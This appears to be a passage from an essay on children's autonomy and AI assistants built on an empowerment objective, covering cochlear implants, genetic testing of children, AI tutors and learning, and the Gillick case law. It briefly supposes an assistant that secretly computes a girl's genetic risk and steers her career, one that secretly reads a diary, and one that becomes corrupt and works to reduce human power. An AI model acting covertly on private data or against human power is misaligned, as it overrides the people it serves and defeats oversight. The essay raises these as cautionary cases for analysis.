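BioEdge (2026) describes a recent argument by a writer named Wallis that defends the choice itself. Wallis argues that being deaf makes possible some life plans that hearing people can't have, and that a hearing child may find life harder with deaf parents. It is also hard to say that Gauvin lost anything. With another donor the couple would have had a different child, so he never had a hearing future for anyone to close. An assistant that counts each person's options would face the same problem, because the choice of donor determines which child will exist. Heitzig and Potham list population ethics among the problems their proposal would have to address. A deaf baby whose parents are considering an implant already exists, so Feinberg's right applies to her more directly.

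Levy's point about how culture is passed on is less comfortable for hearing parents, and *Should all deaf children learn a sign language?* reports that more than 95% of deaf children have hearing parents. These children won't pick up sign language at home unless their parents learn it. Deaf critics can therefore reply to Davis that hearing parents who choose an implant and speech also close off a way of life, and that such parents far outnumber deaf couples looking for deaf donors. *The moral case for sign language education* reports that some critics regard implants as cultural erasure, or even ethnocide.

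Davis (1997) answered in *Cochlear Implants and the Claims of Culture* that a physical characteristic doesn't make anyone a member of a culture. On her view, a deaf baby with hearing parents isn't a member of the Deaf community, and the parents do nothing wrong by choosing an implant. Bradfield adds that an implant leaves the child free to learn both signed and spoken language and to join the Deaf community later.

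She is free to do so only if someone teaches her to sign. *The moral case for sign language education* reports that children with implants usually grow up with a strong emphasis on speech, and that professionals have discouraged parents from signing with them. An obvious compromise is to provide both an implant and sign language. *Should all deaf children learn a sign language?* considers whether hearing parents with a few months to decide about an implant should start signing in the meantime and continue after the operation. Signing would give the baby a language while they decide, and she would still have it if the implant worked badly. Bradfield cites research that links early signing to better results in education and work. But two busy parents would have to learn a new language well enough to raise a child in it.

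*Children with cochlear implants* (2004) found that opposition in the Deaf community to implants for children was already giving way to the view that they are one of several options for parents to consider.

### The infant's options at eighteen

An assistant with an empowerment objective could compare these choices. Suppose its list of goals includes ten adult lives that require fluent speech and four that require fluent signing. The chances below are invented. We can again leave out the discount because the wait until adulthood is the same for each choice.

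| Choice at age one | Chance of each spoken life | Chance of each signed life | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant, speech only | 80% | 30% | 2.76 bits |
| Implant and signing | 80% | 90% | 3.27 bits |
| Signing, with the implant left for her to choose at 18 | 10% | 100% | 2.04 bits |

For example, the second row is $\log_2(10 \times 0.8^2 + 4 \times 0.9^2)$. Doing both gets the highest score, and waiting gets the lowest because an implant at 18 would give her very little spoken language.

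Suppose nobody has told the assistant about the deadline, and it assumes that an implant works equally well at any age. It then calculates that if she waits, she will have an 80% chance of each spoken life and a 100% chance of each signed one. Waiting scores 3.38 bits, more than any other choice, so the assistant recommends it. She would lose most of the lives on the list by following this advice, even though the assistant was trying to keep her options open and did the arithmetic correctly.

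Heitzig and Potham's model can include deadlines, because the actions available to a person depend on the state of the world. But the date has to come from medical evidence, and new treatments can change it. Even if an assistant had the right date, it would miss the problem if it planned only a year ahead, because it would count the operation and months of therapy but very little of the speech they make possible.

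Signing also makes the result less dependent on how the developer lists the goals. With ten spoken lives on the list, an implant with signing beats waiting unless there are more than 33 signed lives, whereas an implant with speech alone loses to waiting once there are seven signed lives. A Deaf critic and a hearing surgeon who would never agree on a list could therefore still agree that an implant with signing beats waiting.

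These figures assume that the parents will put in years of work. If they oppose the implant and her chance of each spoken life is only 30%, even with signing, the score for doing both falls to 2.05 bits, almost the same as for waiting. Bradfield gives a similar reason for letting parents refuse. He thinks implants generally widen a deaf child's future, but a state that forced one on an unwilling family could damage the child's relationship with her parents and might still not give her speech.

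### Why delay doesn't help the infant

Heitzig and Potham's assistant has two reasons to ask for confirmation before an irreversible act. Asking can catch a mistaken order, and it gives the person a little more time to change her mind, which she can't do once the order is carried out. The assistant does eventually obey, because otherwise she could never attain the goal she gave the order for.

In the model, a person who fails to confirm an order loses some time but returns to exactly the same choice. But when parents put off deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant, the choice they return to gets worse each year. If they wait long enough, they will have decided against the implant without meaning to, and that decision is as hard to reverse as surgery. Feinberg's rule doesn't help them, because every option, including doing nothing, is irreversible.

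The baby also can't use the extra time. If we treat a one-year-old's responses as random, an assistant following Heitzig and Potham's formula would obey the first one without asking again. That is an absurd way to decide about surgery, and the assistant would have to find out what to do some other way, most likely by asking her parents.

### A test that gives the same answer later

A child of a parent with Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of having inherited it. No treatment in childhood prevents it, so an early test brings no medical benefit. In a joint statement, the American Academy of Pediatrics (2013) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) advised doctors to put off tests for adult-onset diseases until adulthood in most cases.

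ACMG's technical report *Ethical and policy issues in genetic testing and screening of children* gives their reasons. Fewer than 20% of adults at risk of Huntington's disease choose to be tested. For genes that raise the risk of cancer, between 84% and 98% of adults say in hypothetical surveys that they would want a test, but only about half of adults who are actually at risk take one. Parents therefore can't safely assume that a child will grow up to want her result, and she can't unlearn it once she has been told.

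The same report favors early testing when something has to be done in childhood. Children at risk of familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that leads to bowel cancer, are tested before adolescence so that doctors know whether to start yearly examinations. Under the report's recommendations, parents can overrule a child who objects to such a test, but a teenager's refusal is final if the benefits are years or decades away. In these two examples, the weight given to the child's view depends on how soon the result is needed, though how much that view should count in general is a larger question.

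The statement allows exceptions. A family may find the uncertainty so hard to bear that testing is justified, especially if the parents and a mature teenager both want it. The evidence available in 2013 suggested that children cope with bad results better than doctors had feared, although most of those studied were white and well off. A more recent case report, *Pediatric predictive testing to inform preimplantation genetic testing*, also finds little support for the expected psychological harm.

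In June 2018, the two organizations reaffirmed the policy that accompanied the report by Ross, Saal and colleagues (2013), and no revision seems to have appeared since. *Ethics in genetic counselling* calls the 2013 policy disappointingly weak compared with ACMG's 1995 joint position with another society.

*Rethinking the "open future" argument against predictive genetic testing of children* (Garrett, Lantos and colleagues, 2019) argues that a child has an interest in an open future but no right to one. Parents and doctors should weigh that interest against the child's other interests, and may test her if the benefits are greater than the harms. In the Pediatric Ethics Podcast episode *Right to an Open Future* (2020), Garrett objected that calling it a right makes doctors treat it like the right to life. Defenders reply that rights have exceptions. Lantos mentioned one set of conditions for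 overriding this right, which requires a very important goal (such as protecting someone from serious harm), a high probability of achieving it, and no acceptable alternative. Garrett thinks this is still too strict, and answered that in children's genetics these conditions are almost never all met.

Garrett's main example is a precocious 11-year-old who knows that his father and grandfather both have the Huntington's gene. The boy already suspects that he has it too and wants to plan his education. Garrett sees no good reason to make him wait seven years for a test, particularly since there is an even chance of good news. A defender of the right to an open future could answer that the boy's future self might have preferred not to know, but a rule meant to protect him would prolong the fear he already has. Garrett's approach has the advantage of distinguishing him from a three-year-old who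 has never heard of the disease.

### Results that nobody asked for

The advice to wait is harder to follow when doctors read a child's entire genome for another reason, because they may come across adult-onset risks. A later ACMG statement recommended looking for a selected group of these risks whenever a child has such a test, and set off what Relias Media's *Ethics at forefront of predictive genetic testing in children* calls a "firestorm". One issue was how far the interests of other people, such as a parent with the same gene, can outweigh the child's. The European Society of Human Genetics points out in *Opportunistic genomic screening* that the traditional rule for minors would exclude most of ACMG's list for young children.

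Programs that sequence newborns' genomes must decide for every baby which results to report right away. England's Generation Study, which set out to sequence 100,000 newborns, was designed to report only treatable conditions that appear in early childhood. Parents get the results they need to act on soon, and the rest can wait until the child is old enough to ask for them.

### A wish not to know

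Goal-based power can count the loss of this choice, but only if someone includes the choice in the list of goals. Suppose a girl has ten possible plans for adult life. She has a 70% chance of succeeding at each if she grows up without a test, and a 75% chance if she learns the result at 11, because she can plan around it. We ignore any benefit from learning it at 18.

| What the list counts | Test at 11 | Wait until 18 |
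|---|---|---|
| Only the ten plans | 2.49 bits | 2.29 bits |
| The ten plans, and "knowing" and "not knowing" as two further goals | 2.73 bits | 2.79 bits |
| Each plan combined with either knowing or not knowing | 2.49 bits | 3.29 bits |

In the first row, information matters only because it helps her carry out her plans, so the assistant recommends the test, even for a child who would have hated to know. In the second row, waiting gives her one extra goal, because at 18 she can still either know or not know her result, whereas if she takes the test at 11 she can only know it. In the third row, each plan counts as two different lives, one in which she knows and one in which she doesn't, so an early test removes half the lives on the list.

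A developer could easily leave ignorance off the list of goals, since people don't usually describe it as something to achieve. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing up the list from what language models have learned about human goals. Such a list might well include ignorance, given how many adults decline the test. Even then, the formula would count a wish not to know as one goal among many. In the second row, if knowing early raised her chance of success to 77% instead of 75%, the recommendation would switch back to testing her at 11.

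Garrett wants people to weigh an open future against other interests according to how much each matters to a particular child in a particular family. The formula does a kind of weighing, but it gives ignorance the same weight for the boy who lies awake wondering about his father's disease as for the toddler who has never heard of it. The possible revision in which the assistant learns what each person seems to want would help with the boy, who can say what he wants, but not with the toddler.

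If a hospital had stored a girl's genome and gave the assistant access, the assistant could also work out her risk without telling her or her parents. She would still not know, so the goal of not knowing would remain intact. But the formula uses the assistant's own estimate of her chances, and an assistant that expected her to fall ill at 40 would have reason to steer her away from a career that takes fifteen years to establish. Garrett describes a traditional argument against testing children, which is that parents who know the result start treating a healthy child as a future patient. The assistant would be treating her the same way, and she might eventually guess why. Protecting her choice would mean keeping the result from the assistant as well.

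## AI tutors in schools: help that raises results and help that builds ability

A pupil who copies one homework answer from an AI tutor loses almost nothing, unlike a deaf child who misses the best years for a cochlear implant and can't get them back. Any harm comes from repetition. The tutor can solve most of the thousands of problems the pupil will meet at school faster than she can. If it does, her homework will improve, but she may reach adulthood unable to do the work herself. Several experiments have compared what pupils can do with such a tutor and what they can do without it afterward.

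### Practice with a chatbot, exam without one

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gave nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025. In the fall semester of 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practiced problems and took an exam on very similar ones without notes or laptops.

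Only the practice period differed between classes. One group of students had their textbook and notes. A second had a laptop with "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers also supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The school assigns students to ordinary classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

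The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives average scores for the textbook group and estimates how far each tool moved them. On a scale of 0 to 100, the results come to:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. GPT Tutor's safeguards therefore prevented the drop in exam scores, but its students learned no more than students with a textbook.

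GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time when the researchers typed in the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Wrong answers could have misled the students, but exam scores were not noticeably worse on the problems where GPT Base made more logical errors, its main kind of mistake. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the students had mostly used it as a crutch. The students didn't realize this. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results.

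The experiment covered one school, and it can't show whether the harm lasted because the exam came straight after the practice. The model it used is several generations old. A current one would give far more correct answers, which would make its explanations more useful but also make copying more rewarding.

### Later trials

The strongest result with a more recent model comes from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade classrooms. Half of the classrooms used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterward. Test scores in these classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th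 percentile to the 60th. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

Google ran the trial of its own product with a partner organization, but an outside company wrote and administered the tests. The trial measured the combined effect of teacher, classmate and software, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from Gemini. Gemini behaved more like GPT Tutor than GPT Base, asking guiding questions in 76% of its messages and giving direct solutions in 2%.

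*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a smaller benefit from a longer trial, which followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils who had fallen behind in mathematics practiced on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving them answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than those of pupils in other grades, who had their usual remedial lessons. Practice on Khan Academy without AI seems to produce about the same gain. In the second year, the typical pupil sent Khanmigo no messages on two-thirds of the days she practiced, and messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake.

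*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) compares several other trials in which pupils took tests without AI. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues found gains of 0.24 standard deviations in English and 0.21 on the school's regular exam among 759 secondary pupils. Those pupils used a chatbot in after-school classes with a teacher, and the extra teaching may explain part of the gain. In two experiments in China, tenth-grade physics students who had AI help with homework scored 0.03 to 0.21 standard deviations higher on exams, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

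Very few trials retested students later, and those that did waited only about a week. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic for up to 35 minutes. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test the same day and 0.21 higher a week later. The few who had the chatbot write their essays handed in better essays that day but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. Students chose how to use the tool, so this last comparison may partly reflect which students chose to delegate.

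For children, the evidence on lasting gains is thinner still. In a trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned to program, some with an AI code generator. Those who had it did 1.67 standard deviations better during training, but no better on a test without it immediately afterward. A week later they were 0.41 standard deviations better at modifying code, though the difference was only marginally significant. Oreopoulos and Low also mention a small experiment of their own in which AI help improved a pupil's answer to the next question but had a small and uncertain effect on a test a week later. A test after a week can show whether gains outlast a 90-minute session, but not whether they last into adulthood.

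### Why it matters who acts

Children seem to learn a good deal by making things happen. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), including the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, explain why in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*. They start from a common philosophical account of causation, on which a switch controls a light if changing the switch would change the light. A toddler who only watches may notice that the hall light comes on whenever her father gets home, and conclude that he makes it shine. If she can reach the switch, she will soon learn that the switch controls the light.

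On this account, learning what causes what empowers a person by letting her control more, and looking for things she can control leads her to discover causes. Looking for novelty alone is less useful, because the static on a broken television is always new but a person learns nothing from it. In the experiment, both children's and adults' choices were sensitive to how controllable and how variable the outcomes were. But the participants were free to act, so the experiment doesn't measure what a child loses when somebody acts for her.

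Yiu and colleagues also point out that a person can gain control in two ways. She can learn how the world works, or somebody can change the world so that it responds to her, as an engineer does by connecting a gas pedal to an engine. A chatbot that supplies answers on request gives a pupil the second kind of control. As long as it works, she can complete her worksheet without understanding algebra, just as a driver can use the pedal without understanding the engine. Yiu and colleagues think that improving one's understanding is by far the most effective way to become empowered, but an assistant that can supply answers instantly may calculate that doing so empowers her more.

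In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) studied control in freer play. Children and adults played Crafter, a game resembling Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes with no visible score or assigned goal. Players who got further in the game also had higher empowerment. The variety of situations they met rose quickly and then leveled off, while their empowerment kept rising. Children who talked to themselves about goals ("I need to mine some stuff") tended to explore more successfully.

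These are correlations, and the one with empowerment is partly built into the method. Lidayan and colleagues calculated each player's empowerment from what had happened when she acted, and treated actions she had never tried as having random results, so a player who tried more things and saw them work was bound to score higher. But this would be useful in a measure for tutors, because it counts only the control a child has discovered for herself, and a helper who cut down every tree for her would add little to her score.

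Too much help may also make a child less willing to try. Leonard and colleagues (2021) found that children persisted less after an adult had taken over for them. This may not hold when the helper is software, but a tutor that finishes every problem a pupil hesitates over would take over many times a day.

### Scoring the pupil with and without her tutor

In Heitzig and Potham's formula, a person's chance of attaining a goal depends on how the assistant behaves, so any help she can rely on adds to her measured power. Klyubin's measure also includes such help, because it treats typing a question as an action like any other. This is reasonable for a wheelchair user whose robot opens doors, but it means that a pupil who depends on the tutor can score the same as one who can do the work alone.

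Suppose a girl has ten goals that require mathematics, and the assistant can either answer her questions or teach her. The chances below are invented, and we ignore the discount for waiting.

| What the assistant does | Chance of each goal with it | Chance without it | Power with it | Power without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 95% | 40% | 3.17 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Teaches | 90% | 70% | 3.02 bits | 2.29 bits |

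For example, the last figure in the first row is $\log_2(10 \times 0.4^2)$. Answering scores 0.16 bits higher than teaching if the assistant includes its own help when it measures her power, but teaching scores 1.61 bits higher if it leaves that help out. A longer horizon doesn't change the first result, because an assistant that expects to be there throughout her life will count its help in every year.

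The Turkish experiment is less clear-cut than this example. An assistant that judged itself by practice scores would have chosen GPT Tutor over GPT Base, so the safeguards did not seem to lower practice scores. But GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions, and GPT Base was wrong about half the time. If the model had always had the right answer, copying would probably have produced the highest practice scores. The assistant would also have chosen GPT Base over a textbook, and that choice would have harmed students.

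Measuring only what a child can do alone would also be a mistake. A blind girl may rely every day on an assistant that reads street signs to her. She will never read them by sight, so this measure would give the assistant little reason to keep reading them, even though she can go almost anywhere with its help. A sensible objective has to give weight both to what she can do with the assistant and to what she could do without it.

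### Planning for the assistant's own failure

Heitzig and Potham suggest a change that would do this. The assistant would have to assume that at every step it might stop working, for a while or for good. They intend this to discourage it from making people too dependent on it. The girl's future would then include some years with help and some without.

The amount of failure the assistant must expect before it chooses to teach depends on how it adds up the girl's power over time. With a plain weighted sum, teaching scores higher in the example if more than 8.8% of her future, by weight, comes after the assistant has failed. With the smoothed formula from the stair-gate example, the threshold is 2.9%. Smoothing protected the toddler's present control too much, but it helps here because it protects the girl in the years when she would have the least power.

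The appendix to the 2026 paper sets the chance of failure above $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the outer discount factor. With a yearly factor of 0.99, the chance is more than 1% a year. If failure is permanent and has a 1% chance of happening each year, then on average about 22% of the discounted weight of the next sixty years falls after it, so the assistant teaches under either formula. With smoothing, it would teach even if the yearly chance were a little over 0.1%.

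In a stronger version of the change, the assistant assumes that it may become corrupt and start working to reduce human power. It would then have a reason to teach the girl to check its answers as well as to manage without them, since a tutor she trusts completely could do her great harm.

Neither version guarantees that the assistant will teach the girl. If it predicts that it will break down, it could protect her by setting up a second chatbot, which might take an afternoon, instead of teaching her mathematics, which takes years. To close this loophole, a developer would have to assume that all such systems could fail together and decide whether a calculator counts as one of them.

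Heitzig and Potham also have an untested intuition that, even with no assumed failure, their basic objective would lead an assistant to teach people useful skills. In the example above, that objective favors giving answers, but it would favor teaching if the girl's skill made her more effective even with help. For instance, if teaching raised her assisted chance of success from 90% to 96%, teaching would score higher on both measures. The intuition therefore depends on whether knowledge still helps someone who can ask an AI.

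### Whether adults will always have AI

A critic might say that concern about unaided ability is out of date. Today's pupils will have AI throughout their adult lives, just as their parents have had calculators, and few adults are worse off because they can't work out a square root on paper. On this view, a test without AI measures something that hardly matters, and the Turkish students with GPT Base were learning to work the way they will as adults.

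To argue that answers are the better choice under the smoothed formula, the critic has to assume that the girl will have working help for more than 97% of her future, by weight. That isn't absurd, since many people already have their phones with them more reliably than that. But the help must also be good, affordable and serve her interests, and she has little say in whether a company will keep offering it on those terms.

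Bastani and colleagues argue that people need the underlying skills to catch AI's mistakes. They compare this with aviation, where heavy reliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use it less. The argument was stronger when the model got half of its school mathematics problems wrong. As errors become rarer, checking every answer becomes less worthwhile, but someone who has never learned the subject still can't tell which answers to doubt.

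There is better evidence that people need ability to benefit from AI. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started with stronger mathematics gained more from Gemini, by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial skill. Oreopoulos and Low report that Khan Academy's leaders found that students often struggled to think of questions to ask a conversational tutor. If adults are like these pupils, someone who learned little at school will have less control even with an AI always available. But the trials measured how much pupils learned from a tutor, and an adult may only want the AI to get something done. Google also suspects that motivation and reading ability hold weaker pupils back, and a system that listens and speaks could make reading matter less.

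Another reason for caution is that children may miss sensitive periods, when the brain learns certain things especially easily. *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era* (Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty, 2024) describes these periods and cites research showing that a second language becomes much harder to learn after about 17, and that people who start later are unlikely to become as fluent as native speakers. A girl who lets an AI translate for her until she is 25, then moves abroad and wants to make friends without it, can't get back the years when the language was easier to learn. If she had learned it and never needed it, she would have lost some free time. The case is weaker for algebra, which adults do learn, so the critic may be right about some school subjects and wrong about others.

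Some goals also require a person to do the thing herself. Nobody can learn the violin by asking an assistant to play it, and some people feel the same way about solving an equation. Goal-based power can include this if the list of goals has separate entries for "the problem is solved" and "she solves it". With only the first entry, the list leaves out what her own ability would add, and the critic's conclusion follows almost automatically.

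A tutor that teaches also has to refuse requests. The most common message to GPT Base was a demand for the answer, and a tutor that replies with a hint gives the pupil less control over her worksheet than she asked for. This is ordinary teaching for a seven-year-old, but a 17-year-old who has decided to study music and only wants to finish her last mathematics assignment might reasonably object that the decision is hers. The assistant would keep offering her hints because of the assumed chance of failure, and the formula gives her objection no extra weight for her age.

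## The Gillick case: when a child's own decision counts

English courts have spent forty years deciding how much a teenager's own view should count, mostly in medical cases. The leading case concerned contraception. In December 1980 the British health department advised doctors on how to respond when a girl under 16 asked for it. They should always try to persuade her to involve her parents, and should assume that it would be "most unusual" to help her without their consent, but in exceptional cases the decision was the doctor's.

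Victoria Gillick wrote to her local health authority, forbidding its staff to give her four daughters contraceptive advice or treatment without her consent while they were under 16. The authority replied that treatment was a matter for the doctor's judgment. She sued and lost, then won on appeal. The House of Lords finally ruled against her, by three votes to two, in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985).

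### A right that dwindles

Lord Fraser, in the majority, thought it close to absurd to suggest that a 15-year-old couldn't validly agree to have a broken arm set. He held that parents have rights over a child only for the child's benefit, so that they can carry out their duties. A doctor could therefore prescribe contraception to a girl without her parents' knowledge if she understood his advice, he couldn't persuade her to tell them, she was very likely to have sex anyway, her health would probably suffer without his help, and her best interests required it.

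Lord Scarman agreed but put the point more broadly. He held that parents' right to decide about medical treatment for a child under 16 ends once the child has enough understanding and intelligence "to understand fully what is proposed". This is a demanding test. For contraception, a girl would have to understand the moral and family questions, the emotional effects of pregnancy and abortion, and the health risks of sex at her age. Scarman's test still comes closer to making the decision hers than Fraser's conditions do, because Fraser's last condition leaves the doctor to judge what is best for her.

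Lord Fraser and Lord Scarman both quoted Lord Denning's earlier description of parental custody as a dwindling right that "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice". The Court of Appeal had preferred a fixed age of 16 because it gave certainty. Scarman answered that growing up is a continuous process, and that any fixed age limit should come from Parliament.

The two dissenting judges had different reasons. Lord Brandon argued that a man who has sex with a girl under 16 commits a crime, so giving her contraceptives encourages that crime and is unlawful even if her parents approve. Lord Templeman accepted that an intelligent 15-year-old could consent to having her tonsils out, but denied that she could make a balanced judgment about sex. He also pointed out that a doctor who hasn't spoken to her parents knows only what she chooses to tell him. Like Scarman, Templeman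 considered whether a child understood enough to make the particular decision, but he thought no girl under 16 understood enough to make one about sex.

### Saying yes and saying no

*Gillick* concerned girls who wanted treatment, but the Court of Appeal soon had to consider girls who refused it. In *Re R*, decided in 1991, a 15-year-old in a psychiatric unit refused antipsychotic drugs. According to Medical Law Reports' *Re R (A Minor)* (1992), she could make a rational decision at some times but not at others. In One Pump Court's *Re R (A Minor) (Wardship; Consent to Treatment)*, the barrister who represented her father calls her competent under the *Gillick* test. The judges held that a court could override her refusal whether or not she passed this test.

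A year later, *Re W* concerned a 16-year-old girl with anorexia who did not want to move to a specialist hospital. A 1969 statute makes a 16-year-old's consent to treatment as effective as an adult's. The judges held that the statute gave her no matching right to refuse, and that either a court or her parents could consent on her behalf, according to The Independent's *Law Report* (1992). Anorexia can damage a person's ability to choose, but the ruling also covered teenagers of sound mind. The judges conceded that the ruling could in theory let parents demand an abortion for an unwilling daughter. Lord Donaldson called this "hair-raising" and said that medical ethics would prevent it, according to a news report in The Independent.

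Donaldson compared consent to a key. A doctor needs only one key to go ahead, and a competent teenager, her parents and the court each hold one. If she refuses, the doctor can still use a key from her parents or the court. By Klyubin's measure, she has 1 bit of control over whether she gets treatment when her parents and the court would all refuse it, and 0 bits when any of them would consent, because the doctor may then treat her whatever she says.

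Wheeler (2022), in *Overruling the capacitous refusal of blood*, calls it a paradox that English law recognizes young people's capacity to decide but denies them the right to refuse life-saving treatment. The philosopher Neil Manson defends this asymmetry as a by-product of adults and adolescents sharing the power to decide, as Tucker (2016) explains in *Developing autonomy and transitional paternalism*. A practical argument for it is that doctors normally offer only treatment that seems likely to help, which gives some protection against mistaken consent, while a mistaken refusal can be fatal. But under this arrangement, a teenager's decision is most secure when a doctor agrees with it.

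Parents' power to override a competent child's refusal is less certain than the court's. In the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of D (A Child)* (2019), Lady Hale called it a "controversial question" whether parents' consent still counts after a competent child has refused, and left it open. Parliament has settled the question for informal admission to hospital for psychiatric treatment. If a 16-year-old with capacity refuses, the hospital can't admit her on her parents' consent.

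Courts have kept the power to override a child's refusal of treatment. In 2021 a judge confirmed this in the case of a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness with sickle cell disease, even though the court had found her "mature and wise beyond her years", as 39 Essex Chambers' *A NHS Trust v X* (2021) reports. (Jehovah's Witnesses believe the Bible forbids them to accept blood.) But judges don't always use the power. One example is the High Court's *Re J (Blood Transfusion)* (2024), in which the patient was five months short of 18 and needed keyhole surgery on a blocked kidney. He agreed to the operation but not to a transfusion if something went wrong. His surgeon had done more than 190 similar operations and couldn't recall ever needing to give blood.

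Mr Justice Cobb found the decision "extremely finely balanced" and let the refusal stand. The operation went well. Cobb had considered the patient's age, maturity and reasons, the risks on both sides, and what the patient's life would be like after a transfusion he regarded as a violation. Formally, the court still made the decision, because Cobb upheld the refusal on the grounds that this was in the young man's best interests. Six months later, the patient would have been an adult and the court could not have overridden his refusal.

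### Hearing a child and obeying her

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted four years after *Gillick*, treats parental authority similarly. Under Article 5, governments must respect the right and duty of parents to guide a child in exercising the child's own rights, "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". This is the source of the principle of evolving capacities. A parent who decides everything for a three-year-old should mostly be advising by the time the child is 17.

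Article 12 gives any child who can form a view the right to express it in all matters affecting her. Adults must give that view "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child", and she must have the chance to be heard, directly or through a representative, in legal proceedings that affect her. Justice Douglas wanted the Amish teenagers in *Yoder* to have such a hearing.

Neither article sets an age or gives the child the final say. A judge can listen to a 15-year-old, give her view due weight, and still order the opposite of what she wants. The Convention therefore rules out an assistant that never asks the child, but it doesn't determine how much her answer should count.

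### Why a child's choice might count for less

A child's choices could count for less because they are often bad, or because they are not yet fully her own. If bad choices were the whole reason, we could treat a reckless 40-year-old the same way. Schapiro (1999), in *What is a child?*, looks for a feature of childhood that could justify treating someone as if her life were "not quite her own to lead". She argues, in outline, that a child has no settled point of view from which to govern herself. A five-year-old at the dentist may want both to be brave and to run away, and have no firm principle for choosing between them. Children try on different selves in play, and adults have a duty to help them work their way out of this condition.

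PLATO's *What is a child*, an educational summary of the argument, doubts that this kind of unified will develops in step with our ordinary judgments about who is a child. The Jehovah's Witnesses in the English cases, for example, had firmer principles than many adults, but the judges overrode most of them anyway. Plenty of adults also hold a religion because they absorbed it from their parents, which weakens the objection that such a conviction isn't fully one's own at 15.

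Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, rejects the assumption that age matters only as a sign of mental ability. He argues that even when two people have the same general psychological traits, it can be right to be more paternalistic toward the one at the beginning of life. This fits the law better than Schapiro's view does, since judges override competent teenagers but not equally competent adults. It also explains why a teenager need not take the restriction as an insult, since it reflects a stage everyone passes through rather than a low opinion of her mind. A competent 15-year-old may still ask why her stage of life should matter if she would make the same decision for the same reasons three years later.

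An empowerment objective gives more weight to a younger person's future because more years remain, but the difference is too small for the objective to match Franklin-Hall's view. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, the next 65 years of a 15-year-old's life have only about 13% more weight than the next 55 years of a 25-year-old's. An assistant that overrode the 15-year-old's refusal of treatment would nearly always override the 25-year-old's too.

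The American law professors Dailey and Rosenbury (2018), in *The New Law of the Child*, think this debate is too narrow. They describe American law as an "authorities framework", concerned mainly with whether parents, the state or occasionally the child should be in control. Judges then see a child as either dependent or becoming autonomous, and overlook what matters to her now. Dailey and Rosenbury list five interests: relationships with parents and other people, exposure to new ideas, expressing an identity, bodily integrity and privacy, and taking part in civic life.

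Dailey and Rosenbury also object to making children's rights depend entirely on maturity. The US Supreme Court has held that teenagers are too immature for the death penalty, but also that a teenage girl may be mature enough to choose an abortion. Lawyers struggle to reconcile these rulings as findings about the adolescent mind. Dailey and Rosenbury think the rulings make sense once we ask which interests are at stake in each. They prefer to speak of "agency" rights, which a child can have while still depending on adults, rather than adult-style autonomy rights.

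Their criticism also applies to an objective built from present and eventual control. An assistant that secretly read a girl's diary would invade her privacy without reducing her control over anything, as long as nobody acted on what it learned. But the five interests can conflict, so the question of who has the authority to weigh them remains. For example, Dailey and Rosenbury would forbid most homeschooling after the primary grades to expose children to new ideas, even though some teenagers would want to stay at home.

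### One refusal, three designs

English law combines three ways of deciding whose choice counts. It sets fixed ages of 16 for consenting to treatment and 18 for a refusal that no one can challenge. For consent by younger children, it uses Scarman's test of understanding. When a teenager refuses treatment, judges give the refusal more weight if the teenager is older and less if the danger is greater. A developer could build any of these methods into an assistant.

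A case described in a Gresham College lecture (2021) can be used to compare them. A boy aged 15 years and 10 months has leukemia. The usual drugs give him an 80% to 90% chance of full remission, but he would need blood transfusions. An alternative without transfusions gives him a 60% chance. He and his parents are Jehovah's Witnesses and refuse blood, so the hospital tries the alternative. Two weeks later it isn't working. The facts come from a 1990 case in which Mr Justice Ward authorized the transfusions.

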